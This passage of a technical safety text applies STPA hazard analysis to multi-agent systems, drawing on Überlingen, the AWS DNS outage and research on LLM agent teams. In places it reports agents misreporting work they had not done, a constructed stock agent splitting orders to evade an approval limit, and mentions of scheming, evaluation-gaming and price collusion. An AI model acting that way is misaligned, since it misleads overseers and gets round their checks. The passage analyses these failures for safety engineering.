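A careful analyst could have found the dangerous pair without a second table. Leveson and Thomas allow any relevant circumstance in the context, including what other controllers are doing, so "The dispatch agent sends a robot in while the access agent is opening the gate" is a valid statement. Their fourth step also covers wrong beliefs about other controllers. Standard STPA can therefore describe the problem, but a table with one row for each command includes no prompt to look for it, so finding it depends on the analyst's experience.

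### Contrary commands over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew received conflicting commands from two sources. The accident involved no AI. One aircraft was a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

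Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 ft under the control of the air traffic centre in Zurich. Both also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the ground. When two aircraft come too close, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, gives these times for the last minute:

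| Time (UTC) | Commands | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend | The Tupolev's commander asks the pilot flying to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend | Both aircraft start to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | The Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
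| 21:35:19 | None | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:32 | None | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

Either the controller's instructions or those from TCAS might have prevented the collision on their own. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If only the controller had intervened, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 ft below the Boeing when their paths crossed, judging by the height at which they collided. The combination was fatal because both aircraft descended, the Tupolev on the controller's instruction and the Boeing on the instruction from TCAS.

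The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because the aircraft had no automatic link to send that information to the ground. The Tupolev's crew knew about both commands and had to choose between them. A copilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. One passage in their manuals prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions.

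BFU found no technical defects in either aircraft and no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned. On the ground, however, engineers were working on the radar system, which removed a visual warning of conflicts, and the backup telephone line was faulty. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. He would have had to give his instruction at least a minute earlier to keep the aircraft properly separated. An analyst who considered the controller alone could have listed that instruction as a command given too late, but would have had to compare the controller's commands with those from TCAS to find the clash between them.

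Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when air traffic control tells them otherwise. In 2004 it recommended developing a way for aircraft to send TCAS commands to controllers automatically. The first recommendation settles which command takes priority, and the second lets the controller see that another command exists. The warehouse has no comparable rule for whether a waiting robot or a waiting worker goes first, and neither agent can see what the other is about to do.

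### Placke's search for conflicts

Engineers often combine control systems that different teams designed separately. Placke (2014), in *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, developed a way to look for conflicts between these systems. The analyst starts with the unsafe control actions already found for each controller and uses them to look for places where controllers may work against each other.

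Placke tried the method on three driver-assistance systems in a car. *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA*, which describes the same approach, names three such systems that may interfere with one another. Auto Hold keeps the brakes on after the car has stopped, Engine Idle Stop switches the engine off at a standstill, and Adaptive Cruise Control keeps a set distance from the car in front. They might clash in a queue of traffic when the car in front moves off, because the cruise control may command acceleration while Auto Hold is still braking or the engine is off. Placke reports that the first application of the method found conflicts that would have prevented the three systems from operating successfully on the road.

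An analyst could do something similar with the table for the aisle by asking which other controller could create each entry's context. UCA-6 is unsafe because a robot is moving in the aisle, and the dispatch agent's "send robot in" creates that context. UCA-3 is unsafe because the gate is open, and the access agent's "open gate" creates that context. Both searches lead to the same dangerous pair of actions. With ten entries, this takes a few minutes.

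The approach adds little work because it reuses analysis that has to be done anyway, and it suits systems whose makers never coordinated their designs. But its results depend on the first table. If the analyst forgot that an open gate matters to the dispatch agent, the search would have one fewer starting point.

### Johnson's analysis of coordination

A list of conflicting commands doesn't show how the controllers were supposed to avoid the conflict. *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) analyzes coordination directly. Its extension of STPA, called STPA-Coordination, applies where one decision-maker's safe choice depends on what another does. It adds steps in which the analyst asks how coordination could break down and lead to unsafe control, guided by four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination depends on.

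*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* later applied STPA-Coordination to a certification programme of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, in which people worked with several drones at once. The observed problems included degraded communication, unclear roles, and operators and drones working towards different goals.

Each of these suggests a question about the aisle. The dispatch and access agents communicate only through the status board, which doesn't show what either intends to do. Their roles overlap because each decides independently whether the aisle is free. If the warehouse judges the dispatch agent by orders delivered and the access agent by how long workers wait, their aims also differ. Each of these conditions could explain several unsafe commands, though none is an unsafe command itself.

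Johnson applied STPA-Coordination to the introduction of unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations. It produced hazardous scenarios and recommendations that were not in the official hazard analysis and requirements. He also adapted CAST, the STAMP-based method for investigating accidents, and used it on a 2003 incident in Iraq in which a Patriot missile hit friendly forces. That analysis produced recommendations and identified influences on the accident that were not in the official reports.

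### Kopeikin's analysis of teams

Placke's and Johnson's methods leave the analyst to decide which combinations to consider. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) presents STPA-Teaming, a method for generating these combinations systematically. The analyst groups several controllers that share a process into a team and looks for unsafe combinations of their commands.

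*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) shows how to list the combinations of commands that a team of controllers can give or withhold. If two controllers can each give or withhold the same two commands, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. For each combination, the analyst notes the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. Together, the combinations cover the first two types of unsafe control action, a command not given and a command given, for the whole team.

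A second table covers timing, with eight rows that compare when one controller starts or ends a command with when the other does. In the aisle, for example, it is safe to open the gate after the robot's run ends but not during the run. Closing the gate before the robot starts does not by itself make the run safe, because the worker may still be inside.

Kopeikin directs the search at four kinds of problem with authority: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. In the warehouse they might look like this:

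- **Gap:** A robot stops in the aisle, and the monitoring agent and the supervisor each leave it to the other to find out why.
- **Overlap:** The supervisor and the dispatch agent each send in a robot for the same order.
- **Transfer:** The supervisor suspends the dispatch agent and takes over, but a robot that the agent has already ordered is still on its way.
- **Mismatch:** The dispatch agent acts as if robots have priority, and the access agent acts as if workers do.

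The Überlingen collision also fits the description of a mismatch, because the Boeing's crew gave priority to TCAS and the Tupolev's crew to the air traffic controller.

Kopeikin and colleagues define nine ways controllers can work together, which they call collaborative control dynamics, to explain how such combinations arise. The analyst marks on the control structure which dynamics are present and later checks each of them as a possible cause. The examples on the right are made up, and most would require changes to the present warehouse.

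| Dynamic | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The dispatch and access agents have the same picture of the aisle and of each other's plans |
| Lateral coordination | The two agents agree between themselves who goes first |
| Mutually closing control loops | The dispatch agent sends a robot in, and the monitoring agent tells it where the robot is |
| Shared authority | The monitoring agent and the supervisor can both stop a robot |
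| Transfer of authority | The dispatch agent hands control of a robot to another agent at the end of the aisle |
| Dynamic authority | The access agent may open the gate only at certain times of day |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The monitoring agent takes charge of the other two in an emergency |
| Dynamic membership | A second dispatch agent joins at busy times |
| Dynamic connectivity | The link between an agent and the status board drops out and returns |

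Kopeikin and colleagues also classify teams by seven features of their structure. One is whether the controllers exchange messages, only observe each other or have to predict what the others will do. Another is whether the same designers built the controllers or they first interact in operation, as agents from different organisations often do. They used this framework to examine 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature, and found that systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. They caution that the sample does not represent all systems, but the difference is consistent with designers trying to make machines work together more like human teams.

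Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a concept for crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, and found causes of hazards that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applies the same method to aircraft that must keep laser beams pointed at each other to communicate. Bishop found that the aircraft could lose the link through poor coordination as well as through component failures.

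These comparisons are encouraging but weak evidence. Leveson supervised the theses by Placke, Johnson, Kopeikin and Bishop, so most of the evidence comes from the group that developed STPA. A second analysis may also find something new simply because someone has looked again, with the first results available. A fairer test would give separate teams the same system and the same number of hours, some with the extension and some without, and count the real hazards and false alarms each team reported. The systems studied were cars and aircraft, which have fewer and better-defined commands than most language-model agents, so the combinations are easier to write down.

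### How many combinations there are

If *n* controllers can each give *k* commands, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of controllers. Any of the *k* commands of one can coincide with any of the *k* commands of the other, so the number of pairs of commands from different controllers is:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *k*²

Three agents with two commands each have 12 pairs of commands from different agents (3 pairs of agents × 4 command pairs). Ten agents with five commands each have 1,125 (45 × 25). An analyst who spent a minute on each of those 1,125 pairs would need about 19 hours, which is tedious but possible. The aisle's three agents, which have one, two and one commands, have only five pairs.

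Larger combinations are too numerous to check one by one. Ten agents with five commands each have 50 commands in all. Each command can be given or not given, which makes 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Checking a million of them every second would take almost 36 years, even without considering the timing of the commands.

Checking only the pairs keeps the work manageable, but it assumes that analysts can examine interactions pair by pair, an assumption Leveson and Thomas criticise in older methods. Suppose three agents share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service, and each may use 40 per cent of it. Any two agents use at most 80 per cent, so every pair passes the check. But all three together could need 120 per cent, so the allowance can still run out.

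The analyst can add larger groups where the control structure shows a resource or process that several controllers share. Checking every group of three would be much more work, since ten agents with five commands each have 15,000 combinations of three commands from three different agents.

### What abstraction saves and what it may hide

Kopeikin manages this growth with an algorithm based on abstraction, which also automates part of the search. Abstraction means leaving out some distinctions at first and restoring them only where they matter. A simplified example shows why this helps. Take the two controllers that can each give the same two commands, and ignore for the moment which controller gives what. The team as a whole then has only four possibilities:

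| What the team does | Detailed combinations included |
|---|---|
| Gives neither command | 1 |
| Gives only the first command | 3 |
| Gives only the second command | 3 |
| Gives both commands | 9 |

Each command that the team gives can come from the first controller, the second or both, so there are three detailed combinations when the team gives only one particular command and nine when it gives both. The analyst has nine combinations to examine instead of 16 if only "gives both commands" is unsafe, and just one if only "gives neither command" is unsafe. The reduction grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten agents that could all give the same five commands would have 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possibilities at the level of the team, compared with 2<sup>50</sup> in detail.

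The 32 rows are only a starting point, because an unsafe row may still contain very many detailed combinations. The analyst should divide such a row only as far as the differences affect the outcome. If it doesn't matter which of ten agents opens the gate while the robot is moving, one entry covers all ten. The method also suits early designs, as Bishop points out for the laser system, because the analyst can begin before anyone has decided which controller will do what.

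The risk is that the analyst judges a row safe, and so never divides it, when it contains an unsafe case. Suppose the warehouse adds a second dispatch agent. The row "The team sends a robot in and keeps the gate closed" looks safe. But the abstraction does not distinguish a command given once from a command given twice, so the row includes the case in which both dispatch agents send a robot for the same order. Two robots may then block the aisle [H-3].

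It can also hide differences in what the controllers know. The command "Restart the stopped robot" may be safe when given by a supervisor standing beside the aisle, but unsafe when given by one in an office who can't see whether anyone is in the aisle. Before setting a row aside, the analyst should check whether the command would still be safe if a different controller gave it, if two controllers gave it, or if it arrived late.

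## Explaining how agents interact unsafely when each works as intended

In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst describes the causes of each unsafe control action as loss scenarios. Some causes lie inside one controller, such as a badly written rule. Others lie in the messages, files and services that connect controllers, and an analyst who examines one agent at a time can easily miss them.

A useful scenario states the unsafe action and explains how it came about. A scenario that says only "the agents miscommunicate" doesn't show a designer what to change. In the warehouse, the supervisor's command to restart a stopped robot is unsafe while a person is in the aisle. One scenario for this command might read: "The monitoring agent sends the alert 'aisle clear', meaning that nothing is blocking the robot. The supervisor interprets the alert to mean that nobody is in the aisle and restarts the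 robot while a worker is at the far end [H-1.3]." This shows the designer that the two agents interpret "aisle clear" differently and that the supervisor has no other way to find out whether anyone is in the aisle.

### A starting list

The analyst can start from six failure modes that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) set out for the Gradient Institute in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*:

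- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent makes an error and others build on it.
- **Inter-agent communication failures:** agents misread a message, or leave out something that matters.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models make the same mistake.
- **Conformity bias:** agents adopt and reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent has wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, wants or will do.
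- **Mixed motive dynamics:** agents pursue separate goals that harm the whole when combined.

The list mentions competition for limited resources only briefly, under mixed motives. Overloading a shared resource should have its own entry because it can happen even when all the agents have the same goal.

The six also mix interaction effects with weaknesses that any one agent would show alone. An analyst can tell them apart by imagining the same agents, with the same abilities, working unconnected. If the harm would disappear, the interaction causes it, but if every agent would still make the same mistake, the system is repeating a single-agent weakness. Reid and colleagues moved towards this distinction in their 2026 report by reclassifying monoculture and conformity as conditions that can lead to false consensus, and by tracing every cascade back to an initial error by one agent.

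*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* sorts similar risks by scale: between two and five agents, among dozens or hundreds, and across a whole network. It adds risks beyond the six, such as agents following instructions embedded in another agent's output, or splitting into groups that each reinforce their own beliefs. But three of the seven risks it lists for small groups fail the test above, because a single model can flatter its user, scheme, or behave well only while being evaluated. The taxonomy is most useful as a source of ideas for further scenarios.

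### Errors passed from agent to agent

In a constructed example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a sales chart as "105K units". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The initial error is one agent's, but it leads to a large loss because the other agents act on the wrong figure. The analyst should look in the control structure for any value that several controllers rely on and none can compare with an independent source.

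*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often independent errors make a team of agents fail. If *n* agents each handle part of a task, each makes an error with probability *p*, and any uncaught error makes the whole task fail, then the probability of failure without a check is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is never more than *n* times *p*. A team of four agents that each err 5 per cent of the time fails 18.5 per cent of the time, 3.7 times as often as one agent. If a coordinating agent catches three in four errors, the team fails 4.9 per cent of the time, about as often as one unchecked agent.

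*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. It tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, arrangement of agents and task set. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

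| Arrangement | How the agents connect | Tasks solved | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | They work separately, and the system joins their outputs without checking them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | They debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | They have a coordinator and can also message each other | 45.2% | 5.1 |
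| Centralised | They work through a coordinator that checks their results | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the amount of text the agents produced. It does not show that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks. Counting failed tasks, Kim and colleagues put the amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give 1.18 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for centralised ones.

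The independent teams also exchanged no messages, so their errors can't have spread from one agent to the next. The errors reached the final answer because nobody checked them. The study is therefore better evidence that checking matters than that errors cascade between agents. Barrak's study, which Reid and colleagues cite in their 2026 report, is more direct evidence of cascades. In its team of a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

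A coordinator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection that spreads at first if βρ > δ. Here β is the rate at which agents pick up the error from connected agents, δ is the rate at which they recover, and ρ rises as connections become denser. In its experiments, errors spread quickly through teams that were densely connected or worked through a hub, and more slowly through decentralised teams. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' results, but their coordinators cross-checked the work they received. A coordinator that only relays messages can pass an error to everyone at once. The analyst should therefore record whether a coordinating agent checks what it passes on.

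### Meaning lost in messages

Two agents can exchange an accurate message and still end up with different beliefs. In another constructed example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, one agent manages a city's electricity grid after a power cut and another writes public announcements. The grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is within its technical limits but can't yet carry a full load. The announcements agent takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. They switch on their appliances and overload the substation. The overload is an interaction effect because each agent understood the word as people in its own field would.

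A sender can also leave out information the receiver needs. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot forwards a contractor's flight request but omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is, as usual, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

In both cases, the control structure would show an ordinary arrow labelled "substation status" or "travel request". To find the problem, the analyst has to note what the sender means by each possible value, how the receiver will interpret it, and what the receiver will assume if a value is missing.

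Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), identified 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems. Kim and colleagues describe the taxonomy's three groups as failures of specification, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Miscoordination accounted for roughly one failure in three, according to Reid and colleagues. It included agents that withheld information, drifted from the task, did not ask for clarification, or acted against their own stated reasoning. An agent working alone can also act against its stated reasoning, so even this category isn't limited to interaction failures. The taxonomy appeared in March 2025, and its proportions may not hold for newer models.

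### Wrong expectations of a partner

An agent may know its own job well and still be wrong about what another agent will do. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. Each task consisted of two additions to an open-source program, and the researchers had checked that the two could work together. In one condition, a single agent wrote both. In the other, two agents using the same model wrote one each, in separate copies of the program, and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the changes and tested both additions.

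| Model | Tasks completed by one agent | Tasks completed by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 |

Overall, pairs completed 46 per cent fewer tasks than single agents (558 against 1,039). Khatua and colleagues put the loss at 30 per cent in their abstract, 41 per cent after adjusting for difficulty, and around 50 per cent for the leading models, so the raw counts are the safest guide. A smaller trial with 46 tasks suggests that larger teams do worse still, as the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

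The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashing edits but did not significantly improve the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised. For instance, one agent reported that it had added a check at particular lines, but the check wasn't there, and its partner couldn't verify the report because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the program. In the remaining 26 per cent, the agents failed to share information or answer each other's questions.

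When an agent ignores its partner's plan, the failure comes from their interaction, because each agent's code may be correct on its own. Falsely reporting that work is finished is closer to a single-agent weakness, since the agent could also do this when reporting to a person.

The warehouse control structure already shows a gap of this kind. The dispatch agent needs to know whether the gate is about to open, but has no source for that information. A message from the access agent would close the gap in the control structure. Given the results from CooperBench, the analyst should also write a scenario in which the message arrives and the dispatch agent sends the robot in anyway.

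### Agreement without independent checking

Designers often add a second agent to check the first, or let several agents vote. This works best if the agents' errors are independent. Suppose the warehouse adds a second monitoring agent, and each monitor misses one dangerous encounter in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same encounter only once in 10,000. If they use the same model and always miss the same encounters, the pair will still miss one in 100.

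This is a single-agent weakness that occurs twice, because the two agents would miss the same encounters even if they were not connected. The design mistakenly counts them as two separate checks. A control structure can hide this because it shows the agents as two boxes with no arrow between them. The analyst should write the underlying model in each box, along with any camera or data source that the agents share.

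Using different models helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues (not the group behind the scaling study) examined more than 350 language models. Reid and colleagues report that when two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

Conformity requires the agents to see each other's answers. One agent confidently states an error and a second agrees, which adds pressure on a third to agree. The group can become certain of a claim that no agent was actually confident of at first. This is an interaction effect, because an agent that gives way to the group might have answered correctly alone. Reid and colleagues cite two sets of experiments on conformity. Weng and colleagues found substantial conformity across a range of leading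 models, and Zhu and colleagues found that it depends strongly on how confident an agent was in its initial answer.

The analyst should look in the control structure for a controller that treats agreement among agents as evidence about the process. If three agents report that the aisle is empty but two of them are repeating the third, the controller has only one observation. Asking each agent for its answer before it sees the others' helps distinguish conformity from a shared blind spot.

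### Conflicting goals

Agents can also cause harm by succeeding at the tasks they were given. In a constructed example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, one agent at a retailer has to keep products in stock and another has to avoid tying up money in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent marks every order "critical", so the cash agent requires approval for any order above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of some products while overstocking others.

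This clearly meets the test for an interaction effect, since either agent would be harmless without the other. In a control structure, the warning sign is a process with two controllers that have conflicting responsibilities and no higher-level controller that receives feedback on both.

The experimental evidence is weaker here than for coding agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* cites market simulations in which agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. These simulations show that agents with separate goals can produce harmful group behaviour, but the simulated agents cooperated at the buyers' expense, whereas the retailer's agents work against each other.

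### Many agents and one limited resource

A shared service can fail when many agents make reasonable requests at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets. Waymo said its vehicles are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for remote confirmation before they proceed. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The vehicles are not language-model agents exchanging messages, but such agents can overload a shared service or human reviewer in the same way.

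Such a backlog can grow quickly. In a hypothetical example, 20 operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day they receive 10 a minute and answer almost all immediately. During a power cut they receive 60 a minute, so the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an operator.

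A vehicle that is unsure can sensibly ask an operator for confirmation, but when one outside event makes all the vehicles ask together, a confirmation can arrive too late. That late confirmation is the unsafe control action. A test with one vehicle would not reveal the problem, because an operator would answer immediately. To find such scenarios, the analyst can record the capacity of every shared service on the control structure and ask what event would make all its users need it at once. Vehicles with identical software are especially likely to ask at the same moment.

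### Whether better agents would remove these problems

Developers could reasonably object that these experiments show only the limits of the models tested. Every model in the scaling study and CooperBench dates from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have since appeared. More capable models did better in CooperBench, where pairs using GPT-5 completed six times as many tasks as pairs using the weakest model.

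But the more capable models did not consistently keep a larger share of their solo performance when they worked in pairs. After adjusting for difficulty, Khatua and colleagues found that GPT-5 kept 64 per cent, MiniMax-M2 46 per cent and the weakest model 68 per cent. Coding ability was a poor guide to teamwork here, but with only five models, and so few successes for the weakest, the results don't establish a trend.

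Part of the gap also came from the design of the test. The single agent could read the descriptions of both additions and see all the code. Each agent in a pair could see only its own description and its own copy of the program. A better agent might ask its partner more useful questions, but a designer could also show both descriptions to both agents. The same division between ability and design runs through the other mechanisms:

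| Mechanism | What better agents could improve | What would remain without a change in design |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passed on | They make fewer errors and question more of those they receive | They can't verify a figure if they have no access to its source |
| Meaning lost in messages | They ask about unclear or missing details | They have no reason to ask when a word seems clear to both sides |
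| Wrong expectations | They make better use of what a partner tells them | They can't take account of plans that nobody shares with them |
| Shared blind spots | They have fewer of them | Those that are left still affect every copy of the model at once |
| Conformity | They hold on to correct answers under pressure | The system still counts repeated answers as separate evidence |
| Conflicting goals | They may notice the conflict and report it | They still have incompatible targets |
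| Limited resources | They need help less often | The service still has too little capacity if enough agents ask at once |

The number of agents is a design decision. In Kim and colleagues' study, replacing a single agent with a coordinated team reduced the success rate in a planning game based on Minecraft from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. The team divided up short jobs that one agent could do directly, and used much of its budget on messages. In financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, a coordinated team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Across the study, adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent could already solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Better models may therefore weaken the case for using a team.

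More capable agents can also make some scenarios worse. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that the risk from mixed motives grows as agents become better at achieving their own objectives. For example, a more capable stock agent could find subtler ways around the approval limit than splitting its orders. When a company replaces the model behind an agent, the analyst should revisit scenarios that seemed unlikely only because the old model wasn't capable enough to cause them.

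## Explaining how a controller acts on an outdated picture

For the warehouse gate that opened onto a moving robot, the analyst could write this loss scenario: "The access agent reads 'no robot in aisle' at 0 s. The dispatch agent sends a robot in at 4 s. The access agent does not read the board again and opens the gate at 5 s [H-1.2]." Such scenarios are easy to miss because every reading in the log was accurate when taken. To find them, the analyst has to compare each reading with the state of the process both when the controller took it and when the controller used it.

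### Stale, wrong from the start or misread

A controller's model can disagree with the process for several reasons. In *Limitations on Observability of Effects in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Damodaran and Rowe (2019) studied attacks on computer-controlled machinery, with no AI involved. They distinguish incomplete or incorrect models from mismatches that arise during operation, and show that these mismatches can occur even when the model is complete and correct. In one of their examples, an elevator's controller correctly models the car as either running or stopped, but if the signal that the car has stopped arrives late, the controller still takes the car to be running.

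The cause matters because each one needs a different repair:

| Cause | Example in the aisle | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | Nobody recorded a robot left in the aisle overnight, so the board shows the aisle as empty | Correct the record and the procedure for keeping it |
| Misread | The board shows "robot stopped in aisle", and the access agent takes this to mean that workers may enter | Change the wording or the agent's instructions |
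| Stale | The access agent opens the gate on a reading taken before the robot entered | Get a newer reading or act sooner |

Reading the board more often would help only in the last case. To tell the cases apart, the analyst needs to know when the controller took the reading, when the process changed and when the controller acted, but many logs record only the time of the action.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition for language-model agents. An agent's context is the text that the model receives each time it runs, including its instructions, its past actions and the results that its tools returned. Suppose the agent reads a source *R* at step *i* and gets the observation *o*<sub>i</sub>. At a later step *j*, that observation is stale if it is still in the context and

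*o*<sub>i</sub> ≠ read<sub>j</sub>(*R*)

where read<sub>j</sub>(*R*) is what the agent would get by reading the source again. In their example, an agent looking after an online shop reads in a file that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When the agent has to say whether an order of 60 qualifies, it answers "no".

This definition compares an observation with its source, which is enough when the agent only needs to know about the source itself. But the status board is only a record of the aisle. If the board is slow to show that a robot has entered, the access agent can read it again, see the same status and still be wrong about the aisle. For physical processes, the analyst should therefore compare the controller's model with the process itself and treat a slow record as another cause of delay.

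### Reading, deliberating and writing

A stale observation can cause harm only when a controller acts on it. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) constructs a case in which several agents book a trip using a shared record. The flight agent reads the date, 14 June, and spends several seconds drafting a request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books a flight for 14 June, although no part of the software has malfunctioned.

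Khan calls this the stale-generation anomaly, because the value goes out of date while the model is generating its output. It occurs when one agent reads an item at time *r* and writes something at time *w*, and a different agent gives the item a new value at a time *t* in between:

*r* < *t* < *w*

The new value must also differ from the one the first agent read. In the aisle, only the access agent meets this condition, with *r* = 0 s, *t* = 4 s and *w* = 5 s.

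The condition doesn't cover the case where both commands take effect at exactly 5 s, because neither change comes before the other agent's action. Khan's formal model avoids this case by carrying out writes one at a time, so one agent always acts second. In the aisle, the robot and the gate can act at the same time, so the analyst still needs the table of combined commands to find that case.

To confirm that the anomaly can occur, Khan used a model checker, a program that explores the sequences of steps a small formal model allows. With two agents, one shared item and at most four operations, it found a counterexample five states long. One agent reads the item at time 0, when it is still empty. The other writes a value to it at time 1. At time 2, the first agent completes its operation, still relying on its earlier reading of the item as empty. The same sequence is possible in any larger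 system that follows these rules, because the additional agents can stay idle.

This proof doesn't establish how often the anomaly happens, and Khan's experiments answer this only partly. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, the anomaly appeared in 1 per cent of sessions when two agents worked in strict sequence, in 35 per cent when three agents formed a pipeline, and in every session when two agents both had to read a document before either changed it. Khan acknowledges that the task design determined these rates. Khan also searched a public collection of 1,242 records of multi-agent runs and found no instances in the 600 that could be converted into a suitable form, but few of those runs had agents reading and then writing shared data. The analyst can therefore concentrate on items in the control structure that one controller reads before acting and another can change.

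### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automation that does not use language-model agents can fail in the same way. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in such automation caused a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other organisations. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend.

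Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the addresses of machines that can handle the request. A program called the planner regularly wrote a new plan of which machines to list. Three copies of another program, the enactor, applied these plans. They ran independently in separate locations so that if one failed, the others could continue. Before applying a plan, an enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use. It then updated DynamoDB's DNS entries one by one, retrying if another enactor was updating the same entry.

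This usually took little time. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, events unfolded as follows:

1. One enactor checked its plan, began to apply it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The planner kept producing newer plans, and a faster enactor applied one of them to every entry.
3. The faster enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The slow enactor reached the main entry for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it started but was now stale.
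5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and all the addresses for the main entry disappeared.

Programs that looked up DynamoDB's regional address could no longer connect to the service. Deleting the active plan also left the system in a state that no enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They identified the source of the problem at 12:38 am and restored the DNS information by 2:25 am.

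Both the slow enactor and the clean-up relied on outdated assumptions. The slow enactor treated its plan as the newest. The clean-up treated any very old plan as unused, an assumption that held until the slow enactor put one back into use. A safeguard ensured that each entry received one complete plan, even if several enactors tried to update it at once, but not that the plan was the latest. The three enactors were meant to make the system more resilient, but if there had been only one, no other enactor could have overwritten the new plan.

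AWS does not explain why the slow enactor was so slow. An analyst could still have found the scenario by asking how much time could pass between the check and the last update, since the design set no limit.

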